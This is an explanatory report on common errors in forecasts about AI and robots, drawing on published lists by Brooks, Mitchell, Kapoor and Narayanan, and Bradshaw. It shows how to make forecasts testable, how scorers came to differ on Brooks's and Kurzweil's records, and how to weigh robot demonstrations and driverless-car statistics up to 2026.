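# Common errors in predictions about AI and robotics, and how to check for them

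## What the lists of common errors contain

People have made forecasts about artificial intelligence (AI) and robots since the field began, and many of the best-known ones failed. In 1960 Herbert Simon, one of the founders of AI research, expected machines to be capable of any human work within twenty years. A year later Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, expected something close to the robots of science fiction within ten or fifteen years. In the 2010s newspapers and carmakers predicted that self-driving cars would arrive in 2020. In *Why AI is Harder Than We Think*, Melanie Mitchell (2021) places these cases in a cycle known as AI springs and winters, in which a breakthrough brings confidence and funding, the promised machines do not arrive, and the funding disappears.

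Some forecasts have also been too cautious. Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh (2014), in *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions*, quote a Boeing engineer who said of the 247, an aeroplane that held ten people, "There will never be a bigger plane built."

Several critics have listed reasoning errors that lead to bad forecasts. The roboticist Rodney Brooks published seven in 2017, and Mitchell's paper has four. Two other lists, one for journalists and one for designers of military machines, partly overlap with these. Different kinds of forecast fail in different ways, so a reader has to know which kind they are checking before using any of the lists.

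### Kinds of forecast

A forecast is a statement about the future that events can show to be right or wrong. Armstrong and colleagues use much the same test. They count a statement about future AI as a prediction if believing it should change what someone expects to see, and they sort these predictions into four types.

The most familiar type of prediction is the dated milestone, such as the claim that a machine will pass the Turing test (hold a written conversation well enough to be taken for a person) by 2000. Such a prediction can be checked on its date if someone has specified in advance what observable fact will count as passing, which is called the resolution criterion. Without one, the two sides can keep arguing after the date has passed.

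A scenario is a conditional claim. One of the paper's examples is that mass unemployment will follow if anyone builds an AI that is as able as a person and cheap to copy and run. Nobody can show that this is wrong until such an AI exists. It is also not a prediction that human-level AI is coming, though readers often take it as one. A plan is a narrower kind of conditional claim, in which the condition is a course of action. An example is the claim that scanning a human brain and simulating the scan on a computer would produce AI.

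The fourth type, "issues and metastatements", is a loose class of claims about obstacles or about the field as a whole. It includes claims of impossibility. A single working machine would refute such a claim, but waiting can never prove it. The claim is still easy to hold, because each year without the machine seems to support it. Some impossibility claims are very well founded. For example, the conservation of energy rules out perpetual motion machines. Others constrain the future less than they seem to. The researcher Bruce Edmonds argued from a set of mathematical results that no intelligence can outperform all others in every circumstance. Armstrong and colleagues point out that, even if this is true, a program could still beat every human in every situation humans will ever meet.

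Predictions about the same subject can take any of these forms. "By 2035 robots will clean half the hotel rooms in Paris" is a dated milestone. "If a cleaning robot costs less than a year's wages, hotels will buy it" is a scenario, and a hotel's accounts might already provide evidence for or against it. "No robot will ever make a bed as fast as a chambermaid" is a claim of impossibility, and a single robot that did so would disprove it. Two researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that studies risks from advanced AI, searched for AI predictions from 1950 to 2012 and found 257, of which only 95 gave a timeline for the development of AI.

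### Brooks's seven errors

Brooks is a former director of the Computer Science and Artificial Intelligence Laboratory at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). He was also a founder of iRobot, the maker of the Roomba vacuum cleaner, and of Rethink Robotics, which sold robot arms to factories. His list appeared in MIT Technology Review's *The Seven Deadly Sins of AI Predictions* (2017), an edited version of a post from his own website. In his order and under his names, the errors are these:

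1. Overestimating and underestimating: people expect too much of a technology in the short run and too little in the long run, a pattern known as Amara's law after the futurist Roy Amara.
2. Imagining magic: people credit a distant technology with unlimited powers because nobody yet knows where its limits lie.
3. Performance versus competence: people see a machine do one task and assume that it has the wider ability of a person who can do that task.
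4. Suitcase words: a word such as "learning" covers many different abilities, and people who hear it applied to a machine assume more of them than the machine has.
5. Exponentials: people extend a steep curve into the future without asking what physical limit or lack of demand might flatten it.
6. Hollywood scenarios: people drop one new invention into a world that has otherwise stayed the same.
7. Speed of deployment: people expect machines to spread at the pace of software updates, although hardware costs money to replace and stays in use for decades.

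The first error covers both overestimating and underestimating AI, and Brooks thinks that people probably do underestimate its long-term prospects. He uses the other six to explain why the long term is further off than people suppose. The list is therefore much better at catching forecasts that date an advance too early than forecasts that date it too late. Brooks partly concedes this risk by quoting Arthur C. Clarke's law that a distinguished but elderly scientist who calls something impossible is very probably wrong, and adding that he should be wary of it himself.

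His commercial interest is harder to read than it first looks. The founder of a robot company gains when customers and investors believe in robots, so his doubts about their speed run against his own pocket. But a company that sells robots also has reason to want the public unafraid of them, and the essay opens with an attack on a story in the financial outlet MarketWatch that robots would take half of today's jobs within 10 to 20 years. Neither motive makes him wrong. The business gave him knowledge that most AI researchers lack, such as what a factory's control cabinet actually contains. It does mean that a statement like "I regularly see decades-old equipment in factories" is testimony from an interested and well-placed witness, with no count behind it. (Brooks has also put dates on forecasts of his own, and their record is a separate matter.)

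### Three other lists

Mitchell, a professor at the Santa Fe Institute, wrote mainly about why her fellow AI researchers keep becoming overconfident. She attributed it to four assumptions: that narrow intelligence lies on a continuum with general intelligence, that what is easy for people is easy for machines, that human words such as "understand" describe what programs do, and that intelligence is all in the brain and needs no body. The first assumption was already known as the "first-step fallacy", and the engineer Stuart Dreyfus compared it to claiming that the first monkey to climb a tree was making progress towards landing on the moon. In a talk with the same title, Mitchell gave five fallacies rather than four, according to the workshop report *Foundations of Intelligence in Natural and Artificial Systems* (2021).

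*A checklist of eighteen pitfalls in AI journalism* (Kapoor and Narayanan, 2022) lists common errors in news articles about AI. Kapoor and Narayanan, two Princeton computer scientists, had noticed that many articles mislead in similar ways. According to *Eighteen pitfalls to beware of in AI journalism*, the post that introduced the checklist, they went through more than 50 stories from the New York Times, CNN, the Financial Times, TechCrunch and VentureBeat. They sorted the pitfalls into four groups: flawed comparisons between AI and people, exaggerated or untestable claims, uncritical use of sources with a vested interest, and failure to mention limitations.

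Only one of the eighteen, "unjustified claims about future progress", is directly about forecasts. Most of the others concern descriptions of present systems, which matter here because forecasts start from them. The example under the heading on future progress is a line from a 2021 New York Times article predicting that clumsy chatbots would "eventually become truly conversational". Kapoor and Narayanan fairly objected that such claims are speculation when the writer offers no evidence, but OpenAI released ChatGPT two months after they published the checklist.

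*The Seven Deadly Myths of "Autonomous Systems"* (Bradshaw, Hoffman and colleagues, 2013) is the oldest of the four lists and has the least to do with dates. It addresses people who design and commission machines that are supposed to work unsupervised, and responds to a report by the Defense Science Board, which advises the US Department of Defense. Three of the myths oversimplify autonomy by treating it as a single quality, a series of levels, or a component that an engineer can add to a machine. The other four are that "autonomous" systems really are autonomous, that full autonomy ends the need for people and machines to work together, that a machine simply substitutes for a person or multiplies what a person can do, and that full autonomy is possible and always desirable. Several of these myths imply scenarios. For example, the paper mentions a US Navy programme that began from the belief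 that more autonomous machines would allow smaller crews on large ships, which is a forecast about staffing even though it names no year.

The table sets the entries side by side. The errors in the left-hand column are paraphrased, and some of the matches are less close than others.

| Error | Brooks, in MIT Technology Review | Mitchell | Kapoor and Narayanan | Bradshaw and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
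| A loose or human word hides what the machine does | Suitcase words | Wishful mnemonics | Comparison with human intelligence; re-used publicity terms | Autonomy as a single quality |
| Success at one task passes for general ability | Performance versus competence | Narrow and general intelligence on a continuum | Comparison with human skills | "Autonomous systems are autonomous" |
| The work of people drops out of sight | No entry | No entry | Downplaying human labour | Full autonomy ends the need for collaboration |
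| The surroundings stay the same when the machine arrives | Hollywood scenarios | No entry | No entry | Machines as simple substitutes |
| What is hard for people is hard for machines | No entry | Easy things are easy | No entry | No entry |
| A steep trend will go on | Exponentials | No entry | No entry | No entry |
| Machines spread as fast as software | Speed of deployment | No entry | No entry | No entry |

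All four lists include the first two errors. This agreement carries some weight because the writers were looking at different material, but less than four independent findings would. Mitchell thanks Brooks for comments on her draft and quotes him in it, and both draw on Marvin Minsky, another founder of the field, who coined the term "suitcase words" and remarked that "easy things are hard". A larger gap in the evidence is that none of the four lists compares how often forecasts fail with and without a given error. Kapoor and Narayanan come closest to a systematic method, but they do not report how often each pitfall occurred. The lists are best read as experienced people's explanations of failures they have seen.

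Almost every entry in the lists also warns against expecting too much of a machine. Apart from the second half of Amara's law, the clearest exception is what Bradshaw and colleagues call "under-reliance", in which people hold back a machine that is competent to act. Their example is the early Mars rovers, which NASA micromanaged through a large team of engineers because a mistake would have cost so much.

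### A weak argument and a false conclusion

The MarketWatch story shows what a rule of thumb can do. According to Brooks, the story predicted that the number of grounds and maintenance workers in the United States would fall from one million to 50,000 in 10 to 20 years. He asked how many robots were doing those jobs in 2017 and how many realistic demonstrations there had been, and answered zero to both. This seriously weakens the argument, because the forecast assumes working machines and nothing supported that assumption, but it doesn't settle how many groundskeepers there will be in 2037.

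Logicians use the term "argument from fallacy" for the mistake of concluding that a claim is false because an argument for it is bad. Suppose a reader gives a forecast a 30% chance, hears an argument for it and moves to 80%. If the argument then turns out to rest on a worthless premise, the reader should go back to about 30%, and would need a separate argument against the forecast to go to zero. However, if the people with the most knowledge and the strongest motive to make a good case can only produce a poor one, that is mild evidence that no good case exists.

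Armstrong and colleagues reach a similar result by a different route. Much of their method is finding the hidden assumptions in a prediction, and they observe that this usually leaves more possible futures open. The method also works on pessimistic predictions. The philosopher J. R. Lucas argued that AI is impossible because a formal system cannot recognise the truth of its own Gödel sentence (a true statement that the system cannot prove), whereas people supposedly can. The hidden assumption is that a real program on a real computer is more like an idealised, logically all-knowing system than like a person. Whether that is true is a much narrower question than whether AI is possible.

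A forecast from 1958 shows that a poor argument can have a true conclusion. In July of that year the psychologist Frank Rosenblatt demonstrated the perceptron, an early learning program, on an IBM computer in Washington. He said that future perceptrons would recognise people and call out their names, according to *The machine that learned too early* (2026), an online history of the episode. His evidence fell far short of supporting this. His machine imitated a single neuron, as Smithsonian magazine's *In the Early Days of Machine Learning* explains, and during training in the mid-1960s it classed George Harrison of the Beatles as a woman because of his hair. In 1969 Minsky and Seymour Papert showed that such perceptrons could solve only very limited problems. A sceptic who called the forecast a first-step fallacy would have been right about the reasoning. Yet ordinary phones now recognise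 their owners' faces, using many-layered descendants of Rosenblatt's machine, which needed far more data and much faster chips. Rosenblatt deserves only partial credit, because the forecast as reported had no date, and anyone who bet on it coming true within twenty years would have lost.

Well-argued predictions can fail just as badly. The proposal for the 1956 Dartmouth workshop, which gave AI its name, predicted that ten men could make a significant advance in one summer on problems such as getting machines to use language and form abstractions. Armstrong and colleagues find the proposal careful and well organised, note that its writers had built computers and knew what they could do, and conclude that it would have seemed the most reliable estimate available at the time. It greatly underestimated the difficulty. In 1965 the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, Stuart's brother, who had no background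 in AI, published a combative paper that compared the field to alchemy and correctly predicted that the optimism of the time would fade.

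## Vague claims and shifting definitions

The Dartmouth proposal promised a significant advance in one summer, and it now counts as a failed forecast. A defender could argue that the workshop gave a whole field its name, and that this was a significant advance. The proposal allows this defence because it never states what would count as an advance or who would judge. A reader has to settle what would count as failure before judging a forecast.

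### Making a forecast testable

A testable forecast needs a resolution criterion, which names an event, a place, a date, a quantity and the source that will settle whether the forecast was right. In 2019 Elon Musk, the head of Tesla, said that there would be up to a million Tesla robotaxis (self-driving taxis) on the road by the end of 2020. A few weeks later, in May, Brooks replied on Twitter with a nearly complete criterion. The blog post *This year, let's talk electric, not driverless* (2021) quotes his reply. He proposed counting the robotaxis on 31 December 2020, and including only cars that had no human safety driver, took paying members of the public to destinations they chose, and drove on ordinary streets among human drivers. He predicted zero, and there were none. He had not said who would do the counting, which could have led to a dispute if the answer had been 40 or 400.

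The claim "Robots will soon do household chores" gives no date or number and barely specifies an event. *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions* (Brooks, 2026) reports that one of Brooks's companies has put 55 million cleaning robots in homes. The claim therefore came true years ago if vacuuming is enough, but it could stay false for decades if "chores" means everything a housekeeper does. It would be easier to check if it named one chore that a robot vacuum cleaner cannot do, such as clearing the table after a meal and loading the dishwasher.

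A forecaster also has to decide in advance whether the event counts if a person helps the robot. Brooks (2026) writes in *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01* that makers of humanoid robots (robots with a roughly human form) currently plan to have a person remotely operate the machines in customers' homes. Here, an event achieved with such help will not count.

The forecast can specify occupied private homes in the United States. This excludes the makers' own filming locations, which Brooks describes as film sets with wide, clear walkways. It can replace "soon" with "by 31 December 2030". It also needs a quantity, because otherwise a single robot in an engineer's home would make it true. The head of one humanoid company has forecast robots in 10% of US households by 2030, or about 13 million homes. A much lower threshold would be 100,000.

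The source is easy to forget. Makers publish sales figures, but these include robots that end up in a cupboard, so a household survey would be better. The forecaster should name the survey and say what happens if nobody carries it out. The finished version might read:

> By 31 December 2030, at least 100,000 private homes in the United States will have a robot that clears the table and loads the dishwasher at least once a week, without anyone helping it in the room or controlling it remotely. The test will be a named national household survey or, if that survey does not cover the question, the makers' audited sales figures.

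Two people can now give this different probabilities and find out who was closer. But it covers much less than the original claim, and whoever made that claim may not accept it as a fair version. Armstrong and colleagues think a testable prediction is worth extracting even when its author would object, but they warn against using the process to make a disliked argument look worse or a favoured one look better. They cite Schopenhauer's satirical advice to win arguments by stretching the opponent's claim as far as it will go and narrowing one's own.

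One safeguard is to write an easy version and a hard version of a prediction at the same time. Brooks (2018) did something like this in *My Dated Predictions*, a table of forecasts published on 1 January 2018. For a robot that could get around almost any US home, including its steps and clutter, he predicted a laboratory demonstration no earlier than 2026, an expensive product no earlier than 2030 and an affordable one no earlier than 2035. But the 2018 wording did not exclude small four-legged robots. Brooks added that exclusion, which is sensible, in January 2026, on the grounds that these robots are unsafe around children and can do nothing useful in a home except scramble about.

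### Three faults that prevent a test

A forecast that contains a suitcase word, such as "learning", has no single meaning to test. Brooks (2025) describes riding home in a Waymo robotaxi in San Francisco. The car pulled in behind a parked lorry with green cones around it and waited for a long time. Brooks suspected that orange cones would have given it less trouble. A person who has learned what orange cones mean does not need a separate lesson for green ones, so the forecast "self-driving cars will learn to cope with roadworks" could be true in an engineer's sense of "learn" and false in a passenger's. Forecasters can avoid this ambiguity by replacing the word with a description of what the machine will do.

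Sceptics use suitcase words too. In one of his newer forecasts, Brooks says the dexterity of robots in use "will remain pathetic compared to human hands" beyond 2036. He adds that it may improve markedly and still be pathetic, so whether the forecast comes true is almost entirely his judgement. A forecast of how many of twenty named objects a robot hand could find by touch and pull out of a bag would be much harder to argue about.

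Another error, which Brooks calls magic, is to imagine a technology without limits. *Predictions Scorecard, 2023 January 01* (Brooks, 2023) argues that once people think of a technology this way, nothing they say about it is falsifiable. For example, Dan Luu, who has graded the records of several well-known futurists, notes that Jacque Fresco relied in a 1969 book on computers that could solve basically any problem anyone could imagine. If a computer fails at something, a believer in such machines can always answer that a later one will succeed. Even an enormous claim can be testable, as was the prediction of a million robotaxis by the end of 2020.

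The philosopher John Searle, a sceptic about AI, made a claim with the same weakness. In his Chinese room argument of 1980, a man who knows no Chinese follows written instructions so well that his replies pass for a Chinese speaker's. Searle concluded that a program could behave exactly as a person does and still understand nothing, so no achievement by a machine could count against his claim. Armstrong and colleagues nevertheless extract some predictions from the intuitions behind the argument. One is that the dominant approach of the time, building programs from symbols with labels such as "red" and "block", would not lead to AI. They judge that this prediction was correct.

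A quick way to expose a claim without limits is to ask the forecaster what the technology will still be unable to do on the predicted date. This question doesn't help when a word changes meaning after the forecast, which can make a forecast that was clear when it was made open to dispute later. The only protection against this is to write down the definition at the start.

### How "self-driving" and "flying car" changed

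According to Brooks, a self-driving car in 2018 meant one that would take people wherever they told it to go with no further human input. Many people imagined a family car that needed no driver. Today the term usually refers to a taxi with nobody in the driver's seat, which can call on remote staff when it gets stuck. Brooks is the main source for this change and has a stake in it, but current usage supports his account of the present meaning. The Star's *Waymo is growing faster than ever. So are its glitches* (2026) refers to "driverless cars" in 15 US cities, and Digital Journal's headline *Waymo pulls self-driving cars from US freeways after California ban* (2026) calls the same fleet "self-driving cars".

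A company that uses the looser meaning of "self-driving" for its current service can suggest that the industry has kept its promises. Brooks keeps a chart of forecasts that industry executives had made by 2017, many of them for fully autonomous cars by dates that have now passed, and he finds that none has come true. Tesla even sold software called Full Self-Driving, at one point for $15,000, although the owner still had to watch the road.

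The meaning of "flying car" has changed even more. The term used to mean a vehicle that could both drive on roads and fly, but now it usually means an electric aircraft with several rotors that takes off vertically. Brooks forecast that US residents with enough money would not be able to buy a flying car before 2036. In October 2025 the Wall Street Journal announced that flying cars had arrived, describing a single-seat aircraft that costs $190,000 and took the reporter seven days to learn to fly. If that aircraft counts, Brooks is about to be wrong by roughly ten years. He has the stronger case that it doesn't, because he also forecast flying cars as a percentage of all US cars, which would be an odd measure for aircraft that cannot drive on a street.

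He expects the meaning of "humanoid robot" to shift in the same way, as makers replace legs with wheels and hands with suction cups but keep the name. This shift has arguably begun, since he describes the Baxter and Sawyer robots that his own company sold to factories as humanoids, though they had only an upper body. A forecast about humanoids should therefore state whether a robot must have legs to count as one.

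### The dispute over 2032

Brooks also forecast in 2018 that no major US city would have a driverless taxi service with arbitrary pick-up and drop-off points before 2032, even within a restricted area. He noted beside the forecast that Uber, Lyft and ordinary taxis could already do this. In January 2025 he reported that Waymo had a service in San Francisco that "looks and feels like this", eight years earlier than he had predicted. He introduced a new category, "hemming and hawing", for things that seem to have happened but are not what people had been led to expect, rather than marking the forecast as too pessimistic. His reasons were that remote staff help the cars and that the cars are less flexible than human drivers about where they stop.

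The best evidence on Brooks's side is a comment he wrote on 1 January 2019, which *Predictions Scorecard, 2022 January 01* (Brooks, 2022) reprints. In it he wrote that driverless means no human driver in the vehicle "or even operating it remotely". Every taxi service that companies had announced by then still carried a safety driver, so he cannot have invented the definition to escape a defeat. The 2022 scorecard gives a broader definition, saying that "self-driving" originally also meant nobody in the loop at a company office. Brooks also has a practical reason to care about the definition, because much of the business case for robotaxis was saving the cost of a driver, and paying remote staff reduces that saving.

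He can appeal to the 2018 wording itself on pick-up and drop-off points. After two dozen Waymo rides in 2025, he complained that the car chose where to collect him and rarely stopped right at his house. He says Waymo's taxis sometimes drop passengers half a block from home in the rain. If so, they are not offering an arbitrary drop-off point.

Brooks did not mention remote staff in the forecast or in the note beside it, which counts against him. His 2019 definition does not clearly cover them either. It rules out a person operating the car, but Brooks says that Waymo's staff send advice, such as an instruction to go around a lorry that won't move, and do not directly control the steering wheel, brakes or accelerator. This is remote assistance, in which a distant person advises a machine that otherwise acts for itself. Operating a car remotely sounds more like teleoperation, in which the distant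 person controls its movements. Brooks also argues that "self-driving" implied level 4 on the industry's scale of automation, at which no human should need to take over within a set area and range of weather conditions. But he concedes that giving a car high-level commands is not the same as a driver taking over.

His own usage has varied too. In the tweet about Tesla, four months after the 2019 definition, he explained "truly autonomous" only as "no human safety driver". In the 2023 scorecard he described the San Francisco service of Cruise, a company owned by General Motors, as "truly driverless" after taking three rides in one evening. He reasonably changed his mind when Cruise admitted that staff intervened a few per cent of the time, but a year before that scorecard he had already complained that robotaxi companies neglected to mention such staff.

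His July 2026 change is harder to defend. He had also forecast that driverless taxis would not reach 50 of the 100 biggest US cities before 2028, and he now announced that Waymo-style services with remote staff could count towards the 50. This was generous, because it made the forecast easier to refute, but it was also fairly safe. Waymo had served five cities in 2025, he expected ten by the end of 2026, and even the 15 that The Star reported a month later are far from 50. He did not relax the 2032 forecast to match, although a Waymo car that is driverless enough for the fifty-city forecast should also count in San Francisco. In the same post he still gave Waymo's service as an example of "hemming and hawing", and he wrote that in such cases he wants to claim that his predictions were accurate.

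The case against Brooks is stronger on remote staff than on the limits on stopping places. Even with those limits, a service that picks people up near where they ask and takes them near where they want to go is much closer to what he said would not exist than to the fixed, marked stops he expected to come first. When Armstrong and colleagues recruited volunteers to score some older predictions, they stressed that a prediction had to be useful to a person planning ahead at the time, not just impressive afterwards. By that test, a San Francisco taxi driver who relied on the 2032 date in 2018 would have planned badly, while an investor who wanted to know when taxis would run without paid human help would have been misled much less. The fairest score is that Brooks was about eight years too pessimistic about taxis with no driver, but has not yet been proved wrong about taxis that need no human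 help.

### Three scores for Ray Kurzweil

Those volunteers were scoring predictions by Ray Kurzweil, an inventor and futurist whose measured accuracy depends heavily on who does the scoring. Kurzweil has claimed that 86% of his predictions were right. Luu traces the figure through an article by the entrepreneur Peter Diamandis, who wrote that of 147 predictions since the 1990s, 115 had proved correct and another 12 were "essentially correct", or off by a year or two, which makes 127 in total, or 86%. Luu then graded the Wikipedia list of predictions that Diamandis had cited, as it stood when the article appeared, and arrived at an accuracy of 7%.

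Armstrong and colleagues split the predictions for 2009 in Kurzweil's 1999 book *The Age of Spiritual Machines* into 172 separate statements, which nine volunteers worked through in random order. Each volunteer judged at least ten statements and one judged all 172, making 531 assessments in total. Of these, 27% were "true", 15% "weakly true", 14% "weakly false" and 32% "false", and the volunteers could not classify 11%. Adding "true" and "weakly true" gives the published score of 42%.

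Lateness explains little of the gap between Kurzweil's 86% and the volunteers' 42%. Without the 12 late predictions, his figure would still be 78%, and the volunteers were also lenient about dates, accepting any prediction that had come true by 2011. How partial successes are counted matters more. The volunteers' 531 assessments give a score of 27% if only "true" counts as correct, and 48% if "weakly true" also counts and unclassifiable answers are left out.

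The scorers also counted different things. Armstrong and colleagues worked from one book and one target year, and the Wikipedia list that Luu graded may not match either their 172 statements or Kurzweil's 147 predictions. Scorers can also get different results from the same text if they divide it differently. One of Kurzweil's predictions for 2009 was that people would be harvesting unused computing power on the internet, and that this would create virtual supercomputers with the hardware capacity of a human brain. If only the first half came true, a scorer could record one failure, one partial success, or one success and one failure.

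The judges' standards probably account for much of the rest. Kurzweil either graded his own predictions or commissioned others to do it, and he said that even those considered wrong "were not all wrong". Luu accuses him of rounding up in his favour. In 2001, for example, Kurzweil wrote that people were gaining almost half a year of life expectancy every year, when by Luu's figures the gain was about 0.3 years worldwide and 0.2 in the United States. Grading with that kind of rounding will turn many near misses into hits. Luu had no stake in the predictions but graded them alone. The volunteers' score deserves the most weight because several people produced it by a published method, although one of them supplied almost a third of the assessments. Armstrong and colleagues checked whether this affected the score by averaging each volunteer's results separately, and the percentages changed by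 only about one point.

A percentage also doesn't measure how hard the predictions were. Luu gives the economist Bryan Caplan 100% and explains that Caplan mostly made very conservative predictions and took the other side of other people's bad bets. Armstrong and colleagues call Kurzweil's 42% impressive because many of his predictions were specific enough to be proved wrong.

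## Taking a demonstration for a working product

A forecast with a clear resolution criterion can still rest on poor evidence. Forecasts about robots often rely on demonstrations. A demonstration shows that a system can do something at least once, under conditions its makers chose. This is enough to show that the task is possible, but it is much weaker evidence of when people will be able to buy the machine and rely on it.

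Brooks (2025), in his conference slides *Getting Robots Deployed at Scale*, estimates that a robot technology needs at least ten years of steady improvement after a laboratory demonstration before it works 99.9% of the time. He allows another ten years for each further nine (99.99%, then 99.999%). He presents this as one of his three laws of robotics and gives no data for it, so it is best treated as an experienced builder's rule of thumb.

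### From demonstration to deployment at scale

A new machine usually passes through five stages, and different evidence marks each one.

| Stage | What happens | Evidence that marks it |
|---|---|---|
| Demonstration | The system does something at least once, under conditions its makers chose | An uncut recording, or a witness |
| Repeatable operation | The system does it many times, with its makers still present | A log of every attempt, including the failures |
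| Pilot | A customer tries it at their own site, with extra support from the maker | The customer's record of the work done and the help needed |
| Deployment | Paying or dependent users rely on it regularly under ordinary conditions | Payments, renewed contracts and hours of use |
| Deployment at scale | There are enough machines to matter to an industry or a city | Fleet size, volume of work, accident and recall records |

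Waymo, owned by Google's parent company, repeats several of these stages in each new city. It starts with a specialist behind the wheel, then carries only employees with nobody in the driver's seat, then invites people from a waiting list, and finally lets anyone hail a ride. According to its own posts, Waymo took its first invited riders in Dallas and Houston in February 2026 and opened to everyone there in August. The same step took from April to late June in Nashville, and only six weeks, from 1 September to 14 October, in San Diego and Tampa.

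Announcements can blur these stages. On 8 July 2026 Waymo wrote that it had "over 10 cities" where anyone could download the app and hail a car. It had public riders in at most 11 cities then, and according to its own later posts, three of them (Dallas, Houston and San Antonio) were still limited to people from the waiting list, so at most eight were open to anyone. A reader can check for this by asking who can use the machine today without an invitation from the maker.

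Some faults appear only at the last stage, when a product is used in large numbers. During a power cut in San Francisco in December 2025, Waymo's cars encountered more than 7,000 dark traffic lights in a day. The cars could treat a dark light as a four-way stop, but they sometimes sent remote staff a request for confirmation first. This had worked in smaller power cuts, but this time the requests came faster than staff could answer them, and waiting cars blocked junctions. A trial with 20 cars would probably not have revealed the problem.

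Companies can also withdraw a service after launching it. Cruise was the first to run a regular driverless service in the centre of a major US city, but General Motors suspended the service in late 2023, after a Cruise car dragged a pedestrian whom another vehicle had just hit, and shut Cruise down in December 2024.

### What a robot video can hide

A genuine video of a robot folding a shirt can still mislead, most simply because its makers choose which take to publish. If the robot fails nine times out of ten, a crew that films 30 attempts has a 96% chance of recording at least one success, and viewers will see only the success.

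The makers also choose the setting. They can lay the shirt flat on a table of a contrasting colour, under even lighting, in the room where they developed the robot. The video doesn't show how the robot would cope with a crumpled shirt at the bottom of a basket.

A sped-up video can make a robot look fast enough to be worth paying for when it isn't. A robot that takes two minutes to fold a shirt folds 30 an hour, but at four times normal speed it appears to fold 120. Careful makers print the playback speed in a corner of the video. If they don't, people walking unnaturally fast in the background may show that it has been sped up.

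A humanoid performing a rehearsed dance needs good motors and balance, but if it repeats the same moves on an empty stage, it doesn't have to recognise anything or respond to a change. For this reason, Brooks doesn't count such dances as practical work.

A person out of shot may be teleoperating the robot. Brooks claims that humanoid makers publish videos of robots handling objects on their own, but use teleoperation whenever they demonstrate handling in person. If he is right, a likely reason is that makers can leave failed attempts out of a video but not out of a live demonstration.

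Some demonstrations leave out the task the machine is meant to do. Brooks noticed that promotional videos of electric air taxis often show aircraft with nobody inside, and that many of the flights are entirely over water. Such flights show that the aircraft can fly, but not that it can carry passengers safely over a city.

The most useful question about a demonstration video is how many times the makers tried and what happened on the other attempts. Anyone who can get the system to work repeatedly will have a log and can answer easily.

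### How many successes are enough

Suppose the maker replies that the robot succeeded in all 20 of its attempts. The robot could still fail fairly often. If its true failure rate is *p* and the runs are independent, the chance of 20 successes in a row is (1 − *p*)²⁰, which is 5% when *p* is about 14%. So a robot that fails about one time in seven would get a perfect score in about one of every 20 such tests. At 95% confidence, 20 flawless runs are compatible with a failure rate of up to about 14%.

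The same calculation works for any number of runs. The "rule of three" approximates the result by dividing three by the number of flawless runs, but it is inaccurate when there are very few runs.

| Runs without a failure | Highest failure rate compatible with them, at 95% confidence |
|---|---|
| 1 | 95% |
| 20 | 14% |
| 100 | 3% |
| 300 | 1% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

These figures hold only if the maker reported every run and the runs resembled the work the robot will do for customers. Twenty runs at the same table in the same light are a fair test of how the robot performs there, but as evidence of how it will perform in a stranger's kitchen, they are closer to one run than to 20.

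Long tasks are harder still because each step adds a chance of failure. If a task has 100 steps and a robot performs each one correctly 99% of the time, its chance of completing the whole task is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%. To complete the task 99% of the time, it would need to perform each step correctly about 99.99% of the time. A video of a robot picking up a plate can therefore look excellent even if the robot would usually fail to clear the table.

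The 37% depends on the failures being independent, and they often aren't. Suppose the only cause of failure is glare from a window, which ruins every step on one day in a hundred. Then each step works 99% of the time, and so does the whole task. Recovering from errors also helps. If the robot notices each failed step and can retry it once, with the same 99% chance of success, its chance of finishing rises from 37% to 99%. A machine's ability to detect and repair its mistakes may therefore matter more than how rarely it makes them. A critic who simply multiplies the success rates of the steps will be far too pessimistic about a system that checks its work.

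Cars pose the opposite problem, because their most serious failures are so rare that it takes a very long time to show that a car is safe. Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation, a US research institute, calculated how long in *Driving to Safety* (2016). Human drivers in the United States had about 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. To show with 95% confidence that its rate was no worse, a driverless fleet would need to cover about 275 million miles without a death. That would take a hundred cars about 12.5 years, driving day and night at an average of 25 miles an hour. Showing that the cars were 20% better than human drivers would take about 11 billion miles, or 500 years for the same hundred cars.

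Nobody could do 11 billion miles of test drives, so nobody could have proved in advance that driverless cars would cause fewer deaths. But that many miles are needed only to detect a small improvement in a very rare event. Injuries are much more common than deaths, so a change in the injury rate can be detected in fewer miles. A large improvement also takes fewer miles to detect than a small one, which Waymo illustrates with an exam that 30% of students fail. If ten students in a class of 20 fail, the class might have been unlucky, but if only one fails, the difference from 30% is statistically significant.

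### Driverless cars from 1987 to 2026

In 1987 the German engineer Ernst Dickmanns and colleagues got a van to drive itself along a motorway at about 90 kilometres an hour. Brooks counts this as the first of four waves of excitement about self-driving cars. The second came in 1997 and the third in 2007, when DARPA, the US military's research agency, held a race through the streets of a disused air base in California. The cars had to obey traffic rules among other moving vehicles. Six of the 11 finalists finished. Carnegie Mellon University's car won, and a Stanford team under Sebastian Thrun came second. Brooks dates the fourth wave, the commercial one, from 2010.

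By about 2017, self-driving cars had passed two impressive tests, on an open road and in a mock city, and executives concluded that a working product would soon follow. Of the 20 forecasts in Brooks's chart from around that time, 18 had come due by the end of 2025, and he counts all 18 as failures. He chose the forecasts himself and defines "self-driving" strictly, so a more lenient judge might count a few as late successes, but would still find the dates badly wrong.

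Driverless taxis now work, so it would also have been wrong to conclude from these failures that they never would. Waymo's cars provide more than half a million rides a week, according to *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (Sataua, 2026). Two recent recalls appear to cover the whole fleet, which would put it at 4,488 vehicles. Estimates that Brooks quotes for August 2025 add up to 1,836, so the fleet has more than doubled in about 15 months.

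News reports differ on how many cities have public Waymo riders, but Waymo's own posts point to 15. *Welcoming our first riders in Denver, San Diego, and Tampa* (Waymo, 2026), published on 1 September, gives a total of 14. Las Vegas became the fifteenth two weeks later, as Chen (2026) reported in *Waymo's robotaxis are now available in Las Vegas*. In late October, though, Waymo had still not opened the service there to everyone. The Star had already reported 15 in mid-August, when only 11 cities had public riders, probably because it included the four where Waymo was preparing to launch.

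This is deployment at scale for a city such as San Francisco, but not yet for the car industry. The United States has about 260 million cars, and Waymo's fleet is less than 0.002% of them. Tesla was much further behind at the end of 2025, when its Austin service was still a pilot by this report's definitions. The service had started with 30 cars, each with a safety monitor in the front passenger seat. In October Tesla's chief executive promised 500 cars there by the end of the year, and in November he said the fleet would double, which would make about 60.

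#### The crash record

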